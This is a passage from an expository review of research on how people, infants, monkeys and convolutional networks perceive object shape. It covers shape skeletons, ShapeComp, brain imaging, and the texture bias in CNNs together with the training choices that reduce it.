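To separate the two, Ayzenberg and Lourenco took three objects with different coarse relations and slid one part of each along the central part, in steps of 10% of its length, up to 50%. This left the coarse relations unchanged. They told a new group of 42 students to ignore exact positions and judge whether two objects had the same "overall shape", and gave them practice with feedback. The right answer for an object and its altered version was therefore always "same".

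Students' accuracy fell as the part slid farther, although it stayed above 60% throughout. If they stored only coarse relations, they should have found every step equally easy. When all the models were tested together, skeletal distance was the strongest predictor of students' answers, and GIST was the only other model that explained anything the rest did not. The analysis covers 35 students and excludes seven who scored at or below chance.

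The instruction to ignore positions makes this a good test. Without it, people might have called the altered objects different simply because they could see a difference. Here the position of the part interfered with their judgments even though it was irrelevant. But many descriptions of shape record where parts are, including a plain list of the coordinates where they join. The experiment shows that people have a precise idea of how an object's parts are arranged, and is weaker evidence that this idea takes the form of a skeleton.

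### Skeleton against surface form

The third experiment put the two cues in conflict. It comes close to testing the prediction, based on the geometry, that moving a limb matters more to people than thickening it.

Ayzenberg and Lourenco first checked that skeletons and surface forms were about equally easy to tell apart. When the skeletons were the same, 41 people told surface forms apart 90% of the time. The students in the first experiment had told the same four skeletons apart 88% of the time, and the difference was not significant. Then 39 new participants saw a sample object above two others and chose which of the two was more likely to belong to the same category as the sample.

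On some trials, one object shared only the sample's skeleton or only its surface form, and the other shared neither. Participants chose the matching object 88% of the time when it shared the skeleton and 78% of the time when it shared the surface form. On the conflict trials, one object had the sample's skeleton and the other had its surface form. Participants preferred the skeleton match overall, as did most individuals.

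The preference for the skeleton was modest. In the conflict trials, participants chose the skeleton match an average of only 61% of the time for some surface forms. For another form the average was 58%, which was not significantly different from chance (50%). Surface form clearly still influenced many choices.

Some of the preference may also come from skeletons being easier to match, which the first check was meant to rule out. The two cues may have been equally visible when people were asked to spot a difference. But in the task that tested the preference, participants were already ten points better at matching skeletons than surface forms when the cues did not conflict.

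### Objections to the experiments, and the replies

Ayzenberg and Lourenco raise the most obvious objection themselves, which is that a skeletal model was bound to predict people's answers to some extent because they built the objects from skeletons and made them differ by skeleton. They reply that the other models predicted people's answers too. They also trained simple classifiers on each of those models' outputs to tell the objects apart. On views left out of the training, the classifiers were right more than 75% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

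This shows that the pictures contained other usable information, but not that the other properties varied as much as the skeletons did. A model does better when the property it measures varies widely. If the objects had shared one arrangement of parts and differed in their contours, skeletal distance would have been zero for every pair and could have predicted nothing. The 6.6 points of unique variance therefore apply to this set of objects and do not measure how much skeletons matter for chairs or dogs.

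The models also differed in their input. The skeletal model used the objects' three-dimensional coordinates, while the other four used flat images. Some of the skeletal model's advantage could therefore come from the three-dimensional data rather than the skeleton. A fairer comparison would have included another model with three-dimensional input, such as one that measures how much two solid objects overlap.

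AlexNet, which dates from 2012, was the only CNN in the comparison that was trained on photographs. Ayzenberg and Lourenco chose it because it is simple, recognises objects accurately and had predicted human similarity judgments in earlier work. Those are reasonable grounds for including it, but testing AlexNet alone does not support a conclusion about later networks, and Ayzenberg and Lourenco do not draw one. They say it is unclear whether networks of this kind use global shape, and suggest that networks with feedback connections may come closer to human perception.

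None of the three experiments varied texture. The third compared skeletons with surface form, which is itself a kind of shape, so a person who preferred skeletons to surface form might still prefer texture to both. Ayzenberg and Lourenco cite other work in which adults and children sort new objects by shape when colour and texture conflict with it, but their own data cannot serve as the human results for the experiment with the elephant-skinned cat.

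In a 2019 release from Emory University, Ayzenberg said that the skeleton "may be crucial to recognizing an object so quickly". But participants had unlimited time and could look back and forth between the objects, so they could have compared them slowly and deliberately. Ayzenberg and Lourenco respond that people did equally well in an extra version of the task that showed the objects for only 100 milliseconds, which makes deliberate comparison of the pictures less likely. They leave open whether the brain could compute a skeleton in a single pass from the eye upwards or needs feedback from later stages.

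Ayzenberg and Lourenco had presented the same three experiments at a conference a year earlier, in *Unique contributions of medial axis structure in human object recognition* (2018), and reported a correlation of 0.31 in the first experiment. The two papers are therefore one body of evidence, and the later one is not an independent replication.

The researchers conclude that skeletons alone are not sufficient for recognition, a narrower claim than the press release might suggest. People see whole objects, with contours, textures and colours, and contours may matter most for telling apart objects with nearly identical skeletons, such as two breeds of dog.

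### Properties of the parts

The psychologist Irving Biederman proposed one rival theory, that people recognise an object from a few simple parts and identify those parts by **non-accidental properties**, which are features that stay the same from nearly any viewpoint. For example, a tapering part looks tapered from almost every direction, but its apparent length changes as it turns.

Ayzenberg and Lourenco designed the surface forms to test this theory. They trained 41 people to recognise four non-accidental properties (taper, outward bulging, inward curving, and ending in a point) and had them rate how strongly each surface form showed them. Based on the ratings, the five forms fell into four groups, so nearly all of them differed in these properties. When participants in the third experiment chose an object with the same skeleton and different parts, they were usually choosing it despite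 a difference in these properties.

However, the experiment left out two properties from the usual list. All the parts had a circular cross-section, so cross-section could not distinguish one form from another. Ayzenberg and Lourenco also left out whether a part's axis is straight or curved, because in their objects this belonged to the skeleton. A participant who matched objects by whether their parts were straight or curved would therefore have chosen the skeletal match, and that choice would have counted as evidence for skeletons. The experiment fairly tests taper and bulges as alternatives to the skeleton, but it cannot rule out the theory as a whole.

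### Many measurements of an outline

People may not rely on a single description of shape. *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity* (Morgenstern, Hartmann and colleagues, 2021) collects 109 measurements that other researchers had proposed for flat shapes, ranging from area and perimeter to measures of curvature and a few properties of the shape skeleton.

Each measurement is sensitive to some changes in a shape and not to others. Solidity, as Morgenstern and colleagues call it, is the shape's area divided by the area enclosed by a tight band around it. It stays the same when an animal's silhouette rotates but changes a great deal when the silhouette swells. The direction of the silhouette's longest axis does the opposite. A visual system that combined many such measurements could cope with changes that would make any one of them unreliable.

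Morgenstern and colleagues took all 109 measurements for 25,712 animal silhouettes, put them on a common scale and calculated a distance between every pair of silhouettes. Many of the measurements overlap, and 22 combined dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in the animal shapes. They call the resulting model ShapeComp. In an initial test, people arranged silhouettes of horses, rabbits and mixed animals so that similar shapes lay close together. Distances calculated from the full set of measurements correlated with these arrangements at *r* = 0.63, without any adjustment to fit human answers.

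The figure of 0.63 should not be compared with the skeleton's 0.30, because the two studies used different shapes and tasks, and the answers had different amounts of noise. With familiar animals, people may also group two silhouettes because both are horses rather than because their shapes are similar. For this reason, Morgenstern and colleagues used unfamiliar shapes in their later tests, made by a network trained to produce new outlines resembling the animal silhouettes. They report that ShapeComp predicted human judgments better than both pixel comparisons and leading CNNs.

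Skeletal measurements were among the least closely related to the 22 dimensions. The most closely related came from shape context, a method that records where the rest of the outline lies as seen from each point on it. This result describes how animal silhouettes vary in the model and doesn't directly measure what people use. The skeletal measurements were also crude. One was just the number of ribs, which discards nearly everything about how the parts are arranged. Morgenstern and colleagues say a better summary of the skeleton might do better.

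ShapeComp is still a problem for the argument from unique variance. Ayzenberg and Lourenco compared the skeleton with general models of images, none of which was built to describe the overall outline of an object. ShapeComp, which appeared two years later, was built to do this. If it explained the same 6.6 points as the skeleton, the skeleton's unique share would disappear. Morgenstern and colleagues claim that a model with enough complementary quantities can predict similarity judgments, even if we don't know which quantities the brain calculates. They think the brain is unlikely to calculate the particular ones in ShapeComp, and they do not offer it as a theory of the brain.

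### Right angles and parallel sides

*A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* (January 2026) tested skeletons on much simpler shapes. Its behavioural experiment used 11 quadrilaterals, from a square to a completely irregular figure, matched for the length of the bottom side and the average distance between corners. The 330 online participants looked for the one odd shape among nine on each trial. The other eight were the same quadrilateral in different sizes and orientations. If people find the odd one quickly and reliably, the two shapes must look different to them, so the researchers divided the success rate by the response time to measure the dissimilarity of each pair.

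They compared these figures with a model that describes each shape by its regularities: right angles, parallel sides, equal sides and equal angles. The model measures how different two shapes are by counting the features they do not share, so a square is close to a rectangle and far from an irregular quadrilateral. They fitted this model jointly with a CNN built to imitate the visual system. Both models helped to predict people's performance, but the regularity model's weight was 3.6 times as large as the CNN's.

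The researchers also tested two measures of the distance between skeletons. On these shapes, both predicted the human data better than chance, but significantly worse than the short list of geometric regularities.

Names might have helped the regularity model, since most adults know the word "square" but have no word for a lopsided quadrilateral. When the researchers removed the square, the rectangle and the other shapes with common names, its advantage over the CNN shrank a lot but remained significant. This left only five shapes and ten pairs, so the check is less secure than the main result.

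Quadrilaterals are an unfavourable case for skeletons because they have no limbs and differ mostly in angles and side lengths, which a skeleton records only indirectly. People are very sensitive to a right angle being slightly off, even though such a change can leave the axis almost where it was. The objects in Ayzenberg and Lourenco's experiments were a favourable case, since they consisted of three tubes and differed in where the tubes joined. Adults seem to compare shapes by whatever distinguishes the ones in front of them. That is probably the arrangement of axes when the objects have limbs, but probably not when the task is to tell a square from a rhombus.

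## Experiments with infants and children, and recordings from the brain

Adults have seen and named many objects, so their sensitivity to skeletons could come from learning words or from seeing many members of each category. Babies between 6 and 12 months old have done much less of both. In their 2022 infant study, Ayzenberg and Lourenco cite estimates that about ten common objects dominate what babies of this age see, and that these babies understand about seven words. If babies also group objects by skeleton, a large vocabulary cannot be the reason.

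### What looking time measures

Babies can't tell an experimenter which objects belong together, so the study used habituation. Babies look for a long time at something new and lose interest as it becomes familiar. If a different object revives their interest, they must have noticed a difference. If one of two new objects revives their interest more, they probably find it less like the familiar one.

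Each baby sat on a caregiver's lap and watched videos of a single object, made of three tubes, rocking back and forth through 60°. A video ended when the baby looked away for two seconds, or after a minute. The videos repeated until the baby's average looking time over four of them fell below half the average for the first four, or until the baby had seen 24. Six test videos followed, alternating between two new objects. Both had a new surface form, but one had the familiar object's skeleton and the other a different one.

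In the first experiment, 25 of 34 babies looked longer at the object with the different skeleton. Over the whole test, they did not look significantly longer at the object with the familiar skeleton than they had looked at the end of habituation.

The babies seem to have noticed the change in surface form, so a failure to see it probably does not explain this result. Of the 16 babies who saw the object with the familiar skeleton in the first test video, 14 looked at it longer than they had looked at the last habituation video, but they apparently lost interest quickly. Ayzenberg and Lourenco had also made the test harder by choosing the two surface forms for which adults' preference for the skeleton was weakest.

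The second experiment, with 48 other babies, repeated the adult test in which a part slides along the body. The object with the different skeleton had one part moved by half the length of the central part, so coarse relations such as "one part on each side" stayed the same. Thirty-three of the 48 babies looked longer at that object, and the average effect was 0.38 standard deviations, down from 0.52.

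Another reason the second result is less secure is that babies could have looked longer at one object simply because it stood out more, without grouping anything by skeleton. On the first test video, they looked at one type of object for 6.87 seconds on average and at the other for 10.83 seconds. Ayzenberg and Lourenco treat the two types as equally easy to tell from the familiar object because this difference was not statistically significant, but their Bayesian analysis favours equality by only about 1.4 to 1.

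### How the models took the same test

To compare the babies with computer models, which don't habituate on their own, Ayzenberg and Lourenco attached each model to an **autoencoder**, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a compressed description. They trained the autoencoder on the model's output for each frame of the habituation video. The rebuilding error fell with repetition, and the model counted as habituated when the error had halved, the same criterion as for the babies. They then used the error on a new object in place of looking time.

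For babies and models alike, the score was

score = *D* / (*D* + *S*)

where *D* is the increase in looking time or error for the object with the different skeleton, and *S* is the increase for the object with the same skeleton. For example, increases of 6 and 4 give a score of 0.6. A score of 0.5 is chance.

The skeletal model computed a pruned skeleton from each frame. The other models included two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape. CorNet-S is a network with feedback connections, designed to imitate the primate visual system. ResNeXt-SAY learned without labels from videos recorded by cameras on three infants' heads. The last two were FlowNet, a network that estimates motion between frames, and a simple comparison of pixels.

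Ayzenberg and Lourenco also gave the models the reverse task, in which both new objects had a different skeleton but one kept the familiar surface form. The table shows which models scored above chance on the objects from each experiment.

| Model | Skeleton, first set | Skeleton, second set | Surface form, first set | Surface form, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeletal model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
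| FlowNet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pixel comparison | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet-50, altered textures | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| CorNet-S | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ResNeXt-SAY | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In both experiments, the babies and the skeletal model scored significantly higher than every other model except FlowNet. The four object-recognition networks failed completely on the second set, although they could match those objects by surface form. Training on altered textures did not help the second ResNet-50 on this set. Apparently, a network can learn to ignore texture and still depend on the form of the parts rather than their arrangement.

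However, the comparison was not quite equal. The skeletal, pixel and motion models each had an extra layer that adjusted to the familiar object during habituation, while the weights of the four object-recognition networks stayed fixed and only their decoders learned. The networks' outputs also came from their second-to-last layer, which loses much of the information about position because it averages each feature map over the whole image, so earlier layers might have done better.

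Pixel comparison, a simpler model, also beat chance in both experiments, so a baby could have solved at least part of the task without computing any axes. FlowNet, a simpler model based on motion, did about as well as the skeletal model, perhaps because the objects were moving. Ayzenberg and Lourenco accept that motion may help babies to perceive solid shape. The skeletal model matched the babies most closely, but its lead over FlowNet was not statistically significant.

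### Learning from one object

The babies saw one unlabeled object, yet they responded to its skeleton in a new object with different parts. This supports the argument that a skeleton can be useful after a single example, although the babies saw that example from many angles, in as many as 24 videos of up to a minute each. Whether they learned a category is less clear. They may only have found the two objects similar, and Ayzenberg and Lourenco say that these possibilities are hard to tell apart using looking times.

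The study cannot show that sensitivity to skeletons is innate either, because a nine-month-old may know only a few objects well but has seen them from an enormous number of viewpoints. Ayzenberg and Lourenco cite experiments with newborn chicks, which learned to recognise objects from new viewpoints only if they grew up seeing objects move smoothly. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* treats networks that start from random weights as serious hypotheses about how newborns learn to see.

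Brain scans show that the visual system is organised well before six months. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026) found that activity in the visual cortex of two-month-olds already distinguished categories of objects. Henry's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old* reports that the researchers scanned 130 babies at that age and 65 of them again at nine months. The scans did not test skeletons, and two months of seeing gives babies plenty of time to learn. But the results do mean that the youngest babies in the habituation study already had an organised visual system.

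### The shape bias in word learning

Psychologists described a "shape bias" in children before anyone applied the term to networks. Landau, Smith and Jones (1988), in *The importance of shape in early lexical learning*, showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults a new object with a made-up name and asked which other objects had the same name. These objects differed from the original in shape, size or texture, and all three age groups relied more on shape than on size or texture.

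The preference grew with age. In young children, it was also much stronger when they were extending a name than when they were grouping objects that went together. Landau and colleagues concluded that the bias comes from learning language, not from perception in general.

This is consistent with the infant study, because a baby could perceive that two objects have similar shapes before knowing any words, and learning words could later teach it that shape determines what objects are called. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) cites evidence that children can represent global shape abstractly before they show a shape bias in naming.

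Landau and colleagues compared shape with size and texture, so a child could have matched the objects by their outlines without using skeletons. The infant study instead compared two aspects of shape and did not test texture. A network's shape-bias score is a third measure, which counts answers to cue-conflict images and involves no new words.

### Children and networks at a glance

Older children can name or point to familiar objects, so researchers can give them nearly the same tests as networks. Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise (a mask) that limited further processing. The child then pointed to one of 16 category icons on a card, with no time limit. To stay interested, the children played the role of a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide.

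Some children saw photographs in which up to 35% of the pixels had turned black or white. Others saw photographs with increasingly scrambled local detail. Even the 4- to 6-year-olds recognised the distorted pictures better than networks trained on ImageNet. A third group saw 240 of the cue-conflict images that Geirhos and colleagues had made, mixed with ordinary photographs. On the cue-conflict images, children relied heavily on shape, as adults do.

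The choice of images gave people some advantage in the distortion tests. Huber and colleagues used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, to avoid frustrating the children. The study also compared the children with only nine adults, three per experiment, so it gives limited evidence of how closely children resemble adults.

Ayzenberg and colleagues later used shorter exposures and younger children. In *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025), they report that children as young as three could identify objects shown for 100 milliseconds with a mask before and after. The conference version, Ayzenberg and Lourenco's *Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (2024), tested children aged three to five on objects whose contours were complete, perturbed or partly deleted. The computer models, including some with biologically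 inspired designs, did worse than the children unless trained on more examples of objects than a child could possibly experience.

In announcing the study, Temple University (2025) says that children outperformed the best available vision models, but then makes the same exception for models with more experience. The finding mainly concerns how much data people and networks need. Huber and colleagues similarly note that networks can match human performance on distorted photographs after training on sets of 14 million to 3.6 billion images.

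It is also hard to compare how much visual experience children and networks have had. A network usually trains on separate photographs, whereas a child sees the same cup for minutes at a time from continuously changing angles, so the number of "images" in a childhood depends on how often one samples that view. Still, three-year-olds clearly learn from far fewer kinds of objects and far fewer labels than a large network does.

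The children's success in both studies is evidence that they used some description of shape that still works when contours are rough or broken. Neither study shows whether that description was a skeleton or something else.

### Neurons that respond to axes

Brain recordings can test for skeletons more directly. The most detailed are from the macaque monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. Theorists had long predicted a code based on the medial axis, but earlier recordings from this area had found neurons that responded to pieces of an object's boundary or surface.

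Hung, Carlson and Connor (2012), in *Medial Axis Shape Coding in Macaque Inferotemporal Cortex*, recorded from 111 neurons in two monkeys. They could not test every possible shape, so they used each neuron's responses to choose which shapes to show next. A computer generated solid shapes, then produced variants of the ones that made the neuron fire most strongly. They then looked for the arrangement of axis pieces and surface pieces that best predicted the neuron's responses.

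Some neurons responded to particular arrangements of axes, made up of one to twelve pieces. Most responded to a combination of axis and surface. For example, a neuron might respond most strongly to a bent limb with a rounded end. The brain, at least in monkeys, therefore seems to represent surface form along with the skeleton. Surface form also influenced adults' choices in the matching task.

### Matching activity patterns to a model

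In people, researchers usually have to rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. Researchers can learn little about an object's shape from one voxel, but the pattern across thousands may differ reliably from one object to another.

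In *Cortical representation of medial axis structure*, Lescroart and Biederman (2013) used such patterns to decode the skeletons of novel objects. Decoding means training a program on some scans to tell from brain activity which kind of object a person was viewing, then testing it on other scans. Decoding worked in V3, an area fairly early in the visual pathway, and in the lateral occipital cortex (LO), a later area that responds more to intact objects than to scrambled ones.

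Successful decoding shows that the patterns differ, but changing an object's skeleton also changes its outline and much else in the picture. In *Skeletal representations of shape in the human visual cortex*, Ayzenberg, Kamps and colleagues (2022) criticise the earlier study for not comparing skeletons with other models of vision. They used representational similarity analysis, which tests whether objects that are similar according to a model also produce similar activity in a brain area.

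The analysis first correlates the voxel pattern for one object with the pattern for another, then subtracts the correlation from 1 to get the pair's dissimilarity. Repeating this for every pair produces a table for the brain area, and the model's distances form a second table. Here is an invented example with three objects.

| Pair | Correlation of voxel patterns | Brain dissimilarity | Skeletal distance |
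|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last two columns are almost perfectly correlated (*r* is above 0.99), so this imaginary area responds differently to objects with different skeletons. The method compares only the two sets of dissimilarities, so it doesn't need to match particular voxels to particular parts of the model. Researchers can then run the same tests of unique variance on these dissimilarities as on people's judgments.

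### Skeletons in V3 and LO

Ayzenberg and colleagues showed 12 objects to 20 adults. The objects were made from six skeletons with two surface forms each, and they form 66 pairs. Each object appeared 225 times, for 600 milliseconds each time, while participants watched for a separate target object.

Skeletal distance correlated with differences between brain responses in five visual areas (V1 to V4 and LO), at *r* = 0.35 to 0.67. The correlation in V1 is a reason not to read too much into these figures, because V1, the first visual area in the cortex, responds mostly to small edges, which change whenever the skeleton does.

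Ayzenberg and colleagues controlled for the four other models from their behavioural work and found that the skeletal model explained unique variance only in V3 and LO. This unique variance was 6.0% of the variance that all the models jointly explained in V3, and 27.4% in LO.

Among pairs with different surface forms, skeletal distance still correlated with the dissimilarities in V3 (*r* = 0.77) and LO (*r* = 0.47), so a shared surface form cannot explain the correlation.

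Ayzenberg and colleagues tested whether the skeletal model's advantage came from its three-dimensional input. They replaced the model with a skeleton computed from the object's silhouette, and the unique share rose slightly, to 10.7% in V3 and 28.4% in LO.

The choice of CNN made more difference. When VGG-19, a deeper network, replaced AlexNet, the skeleton's unique share in LO fell by about half, to 14%, and was no longer statistically significant. The skeleton's share remained significant in V3, and in LO when that area's borders were defined in three other ways. The evidence for LO is decent, but it depends somewhat on which model the skeleton is compared with.

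Twelve artificial objects made of tubes are also a narrow sample. Ayzenberg and colleagues cite two other studies that found a unique response to skeletons in natural images and expect their own result to extend to real objects, but they did not test this.

### Sensitivity and use

A brain area can be sensitive to skeletons even if people don't use skeletons to recognise objects. The participants in the scanner did not have to sort or compare the objects, but their brain activity correlated with earlier judgments by other people who had discriminated between the same objects (0.81 for V3 and 0.46 for LO). Another property that affects both brain activity and judgments could produce the same correlation.

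V3 may also compute something like a skeleton to help separate an object from its background. Before the visual system can recognise a cat behind a fence, it has to work out which contours belong to the cat. In one theory, cells in the neighbouring area V2 signal which side of a contour the object is on, and "grouping cells" in the next area coordinate the V2 cells whose contours belong to the same object. The grouping cells that respond to a shape lie along its skeleton. Ayzenberg and colleagues suggest that human V3 may contain these grouping cells, but fMRI cannot pick them out.

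Brain damage provides better evidence of use because it shows what people can no longer do. Ayzenberg and colleagues cite patients with damage to LO who can perceive an object's parts but have trouble perceiving how they are arranged. This suggests that LO contributes to perceiving global shape. The patients' difficulty would be consistent with any description that records the arrangement of parts, with or without axes. A more specific test would disrupt the response to skeletons while leaving other information about arrangement intact, which fMRI alone cannot do. fMRI also can't show whether the skeletal response arises in the first sweep of activity from the eye or depends on feedback from later areas.

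### Texture-like responses to objects

In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) found a reason to doubt that the visual cortex explicitly represents global shape. They generated versions of photographs that kept an object's complex visual features but scrambled their positions. A scrambled image of a dog, for example, might still have patches of fur and bits of an eye or leg, but they would not form a whole dog.

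People could easily pick out the real object among these scrambled versions. Jagadeesh and Gardner then tried to do the same task using fMRI responses from category-selective areas of the visual cortex, but failed because the responses to real and scrambled objects were too similar. A model of macaque inferotemporal cortex and CNNs trained on ImageNet failed in the same way. Noise in the fMRI data is an unlikely explanation, since the same data could predict how well people sorted images into categories.

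The brain responses did contain some information about arrangement. When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted parts of the response differently, choosing the weights separately for each image, the result was more sensitive to the natural arrangement. They conclude that these areas provide a flexible set of texture-like features, from which another process can learn to identify objects. A later stage, which the experiment does not locate, would then read out global shape by giving more weight to the signals that carry it.

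This is partly compatible with the evidence for skeletons. Ayzenberg and colleagues found no sign of skeletons in three later areas, two that respond selectively to bodies and one that responds to objects. Their positive result for LO is harder to reconcile with a texture-like code, but the two studies used very different pictures. Objects with different skeletons also have different bends and junctions, so an area that detected these features but ignored their positions might still distinguish many of the objects. The rival models control for some of these features, but probably not all. A better test would be to scan people while they look at the tube objects and at scrambled versions with the same bends and junctions. If LO represents the skeleton, its responses should change greatly when the parts are scrambled.

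If CNNs and the human visual cortex both respond to a scrambled image of a dog much as they do to a real one, as Jagadeesh and Gardner's result suggests, the difference between people's reliance on shape and networks' reliance on texture may come less from the features each detects than from how a later stage uses them. In a standard CNN, that stage is the final layer, which can label most ordinary photographs correctly without using the arrangement of an object's parts.

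## Tests that set shape against texture

Ordinary photographs of cats show both their shape and their fur, so a network that identifies the cats correctly could be using either. Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing the texture from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. Both people and networks recognised nearly all the objects in colour or in grey. When they were filled with black or reduced to line drawings of their edges, the networks' accuracy fell much further than people's.

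This could mean that the networks depended on texture, or only that they had never seen a line drawing, since networks trained on photographs tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs and contain both shape and texture cues.

### Putting elephant skin on a cat

The method, called style transfer, combines an object photograph with a picture of a texture. A program runs both through a CNN that has already learned to classify photographs. From the cat photograph it keeps the feature maps of a deep layer, which record roughly what is where. From the elephant skin it keeps only a table of which features occur together. The entry for feature maps *i* and *j* is

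*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*) × *F*ⱼ(*p*)

where *F*ᵢ(*p*) is the value of map *i* at position *p*, and the sum runs over all positions. For example, if one map has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions and another has 1, 0, 0, 1, only the first position contributes and the entry is 1. Shuffling the positions of both maps in the same way leaves it at 1. The table therefore records that grey patches and wrinkles go together, but not where they were. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image, a little at a time, until its deep maps resemble the cat's and its table resembles the elephant skin's.

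Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, bicycle, bottle and oven, with ten object photographs and three texture pictures for each. They kept only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, because a network that can't recognise elephant skin on its own won't classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

The 160 objects and 48 textures could make 7,680 combinations, too many for one person to view in a session. The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total (16 × 16 × 5). In 80 of these the categories match, as with a bicycle that has a bicycle texture, so only the other 1,200 count towards the score.

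Ten people saw all the images in a session of about 47 minutes. On each trial, a square appeared for 300 milliseconds to show them where to look, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds and a patch of visual noise for another 200. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds for the image, but only 200 fits the stated length of a trial.) The noise limits feedback processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. People then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them there was no right or wrong answer.

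The four networks received the same images. They had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the researchers grouped these into the 16 broader categories. For example, they counted "tabby cat" as "cat".

### The score

The shape-bias score is

*N*shape ÷ (*N*shape + *N*texture)

where *N*shape is the number of images named by their shape and *N*texture the number named by their texture. A ResNet-50 trained by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, provides a real example. It named 11.7% of the images by shape and 48.4% by texture, so its score is 11.7 ÷ (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The other 39.9% of its answers matched neither cue and do not affect the score.

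The original experiment gave these results:

| Recogniser | By shape | By texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks named more images by texture than by shape, but by very different margins. AlexNet, the oldest, was fairly close to an even split.

Geirhos and colleagues checked whether the result was specific to their choice of networks by testing a very deep network, a densely connected one and a very compact one. All three were also biased towards texture. So was a network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, which suggests that the bias is not specific to ImageNet.

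Geirhos and colleagues also made conflict images without style transfer, by cutting object silhouettes out of texture pictures. Another 32 people again answered mostly by shape. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, but the researchers consider them harder to interpret because they separate texture from shape less clearly than the style-transfer images do.

In two further experiments, people were told which cue to use. Ten people who were told to answer by shape did almost exactly what the first group had done without being told. Another ten tried to ignore the shapes and name the textures, but their shape score was still about 70%. Hermann and colleagues analysed this group's answers and found that it had named the right texture for only 14.2% of the images, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. People may find it hard to ignore a shape, but some of the textures may also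 have been hard to name. Either way, this group was far worse at naming the textures than the ResNet-50, which had not been instructed to use texture.

### Why texture won

Brendel and Bethge showed with BagNets that small patches are often enough to label a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet using squares 9 pixels wide had the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Because a network can do this well with almost no view of an object's outline, training on these photographs puts little pressure on it to learn outlines.

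A CNN might still learn texture more easily because of its design. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to classify conflict images either by shape or by texture. They used three sets of images: the cue-conflict images, photographs with different kinds of noise (treated as the texture), and large letters made of small copies of another letter. The letters give the fairest comparison because the large letter and the small ones differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter than the small ones.

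If CNNs can learn shape this readily, their texture bias more likely comes from how researchers usually train them on photographs. One possible cause is random cropping. To get more variety from each picture, standard training software repeatedly cuts out a random rectangle, covering 8% to 100% of the picture, and stretches it to full size. A crop from a cat photograph may show the fur on the cat's flank but none of its outline, and it is still labeled "cat".

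Hermann and colleagues replaced the random crops with centre crops. The scores rose from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet, from 11.2% to 15.8% for VGG-16 and from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50. But ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

They then went back to random crops and added other changes to ResNet-50's training one at a time. Each row in this table includes all the changes above it.

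| Training | Named by shape | Named by texture | Score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colours distorted | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
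| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network has the same architecture as the first and learned from the same photographs, but its score is more than three times as high. It still named only 38.3% of the images by shape, because it gave many answers that matched neither cue. (Training ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its score further, to 81%, in the study by Geirhos and colleagues.)

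Other changes mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained without labels to match differently distorted copies of the same photograph scored 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels in the usual way. But when Hermann and colleagues added the same distortions to training with labels, the score rose to 40.4%, so the distortions probably account for the improvement.

Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with self-attention barely changed its score, from 23.2% to 20.2%. However, that version could attend only to nearby positions, so the result does not rule out an effect of self-attention in a ViT, where every patch can attend to every other. CorNet-S, designed to imitate the primate visual system, scored 20.3%.

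Architecture still matters somewhat. With standard cropping, AlexNet scored 17 points more than VGG-16, nearly twice the effect of changing ResNet-50's crops, but the full set of training changes moved ResNet-50 by almost 43 points. Comparisons between studies are less reliable. AlexNet scored 42.9% in the original experiment and 28.2% when Hermann and colleagues trained it, so a difference of a few points between two papers may mean nothing.

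### Shape information that the network does not use

A network that classifies images by texture may still contain information about shape. To test for this, Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and fed the output of one layer at a time into a simple classifier. They trained the classifier to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images.

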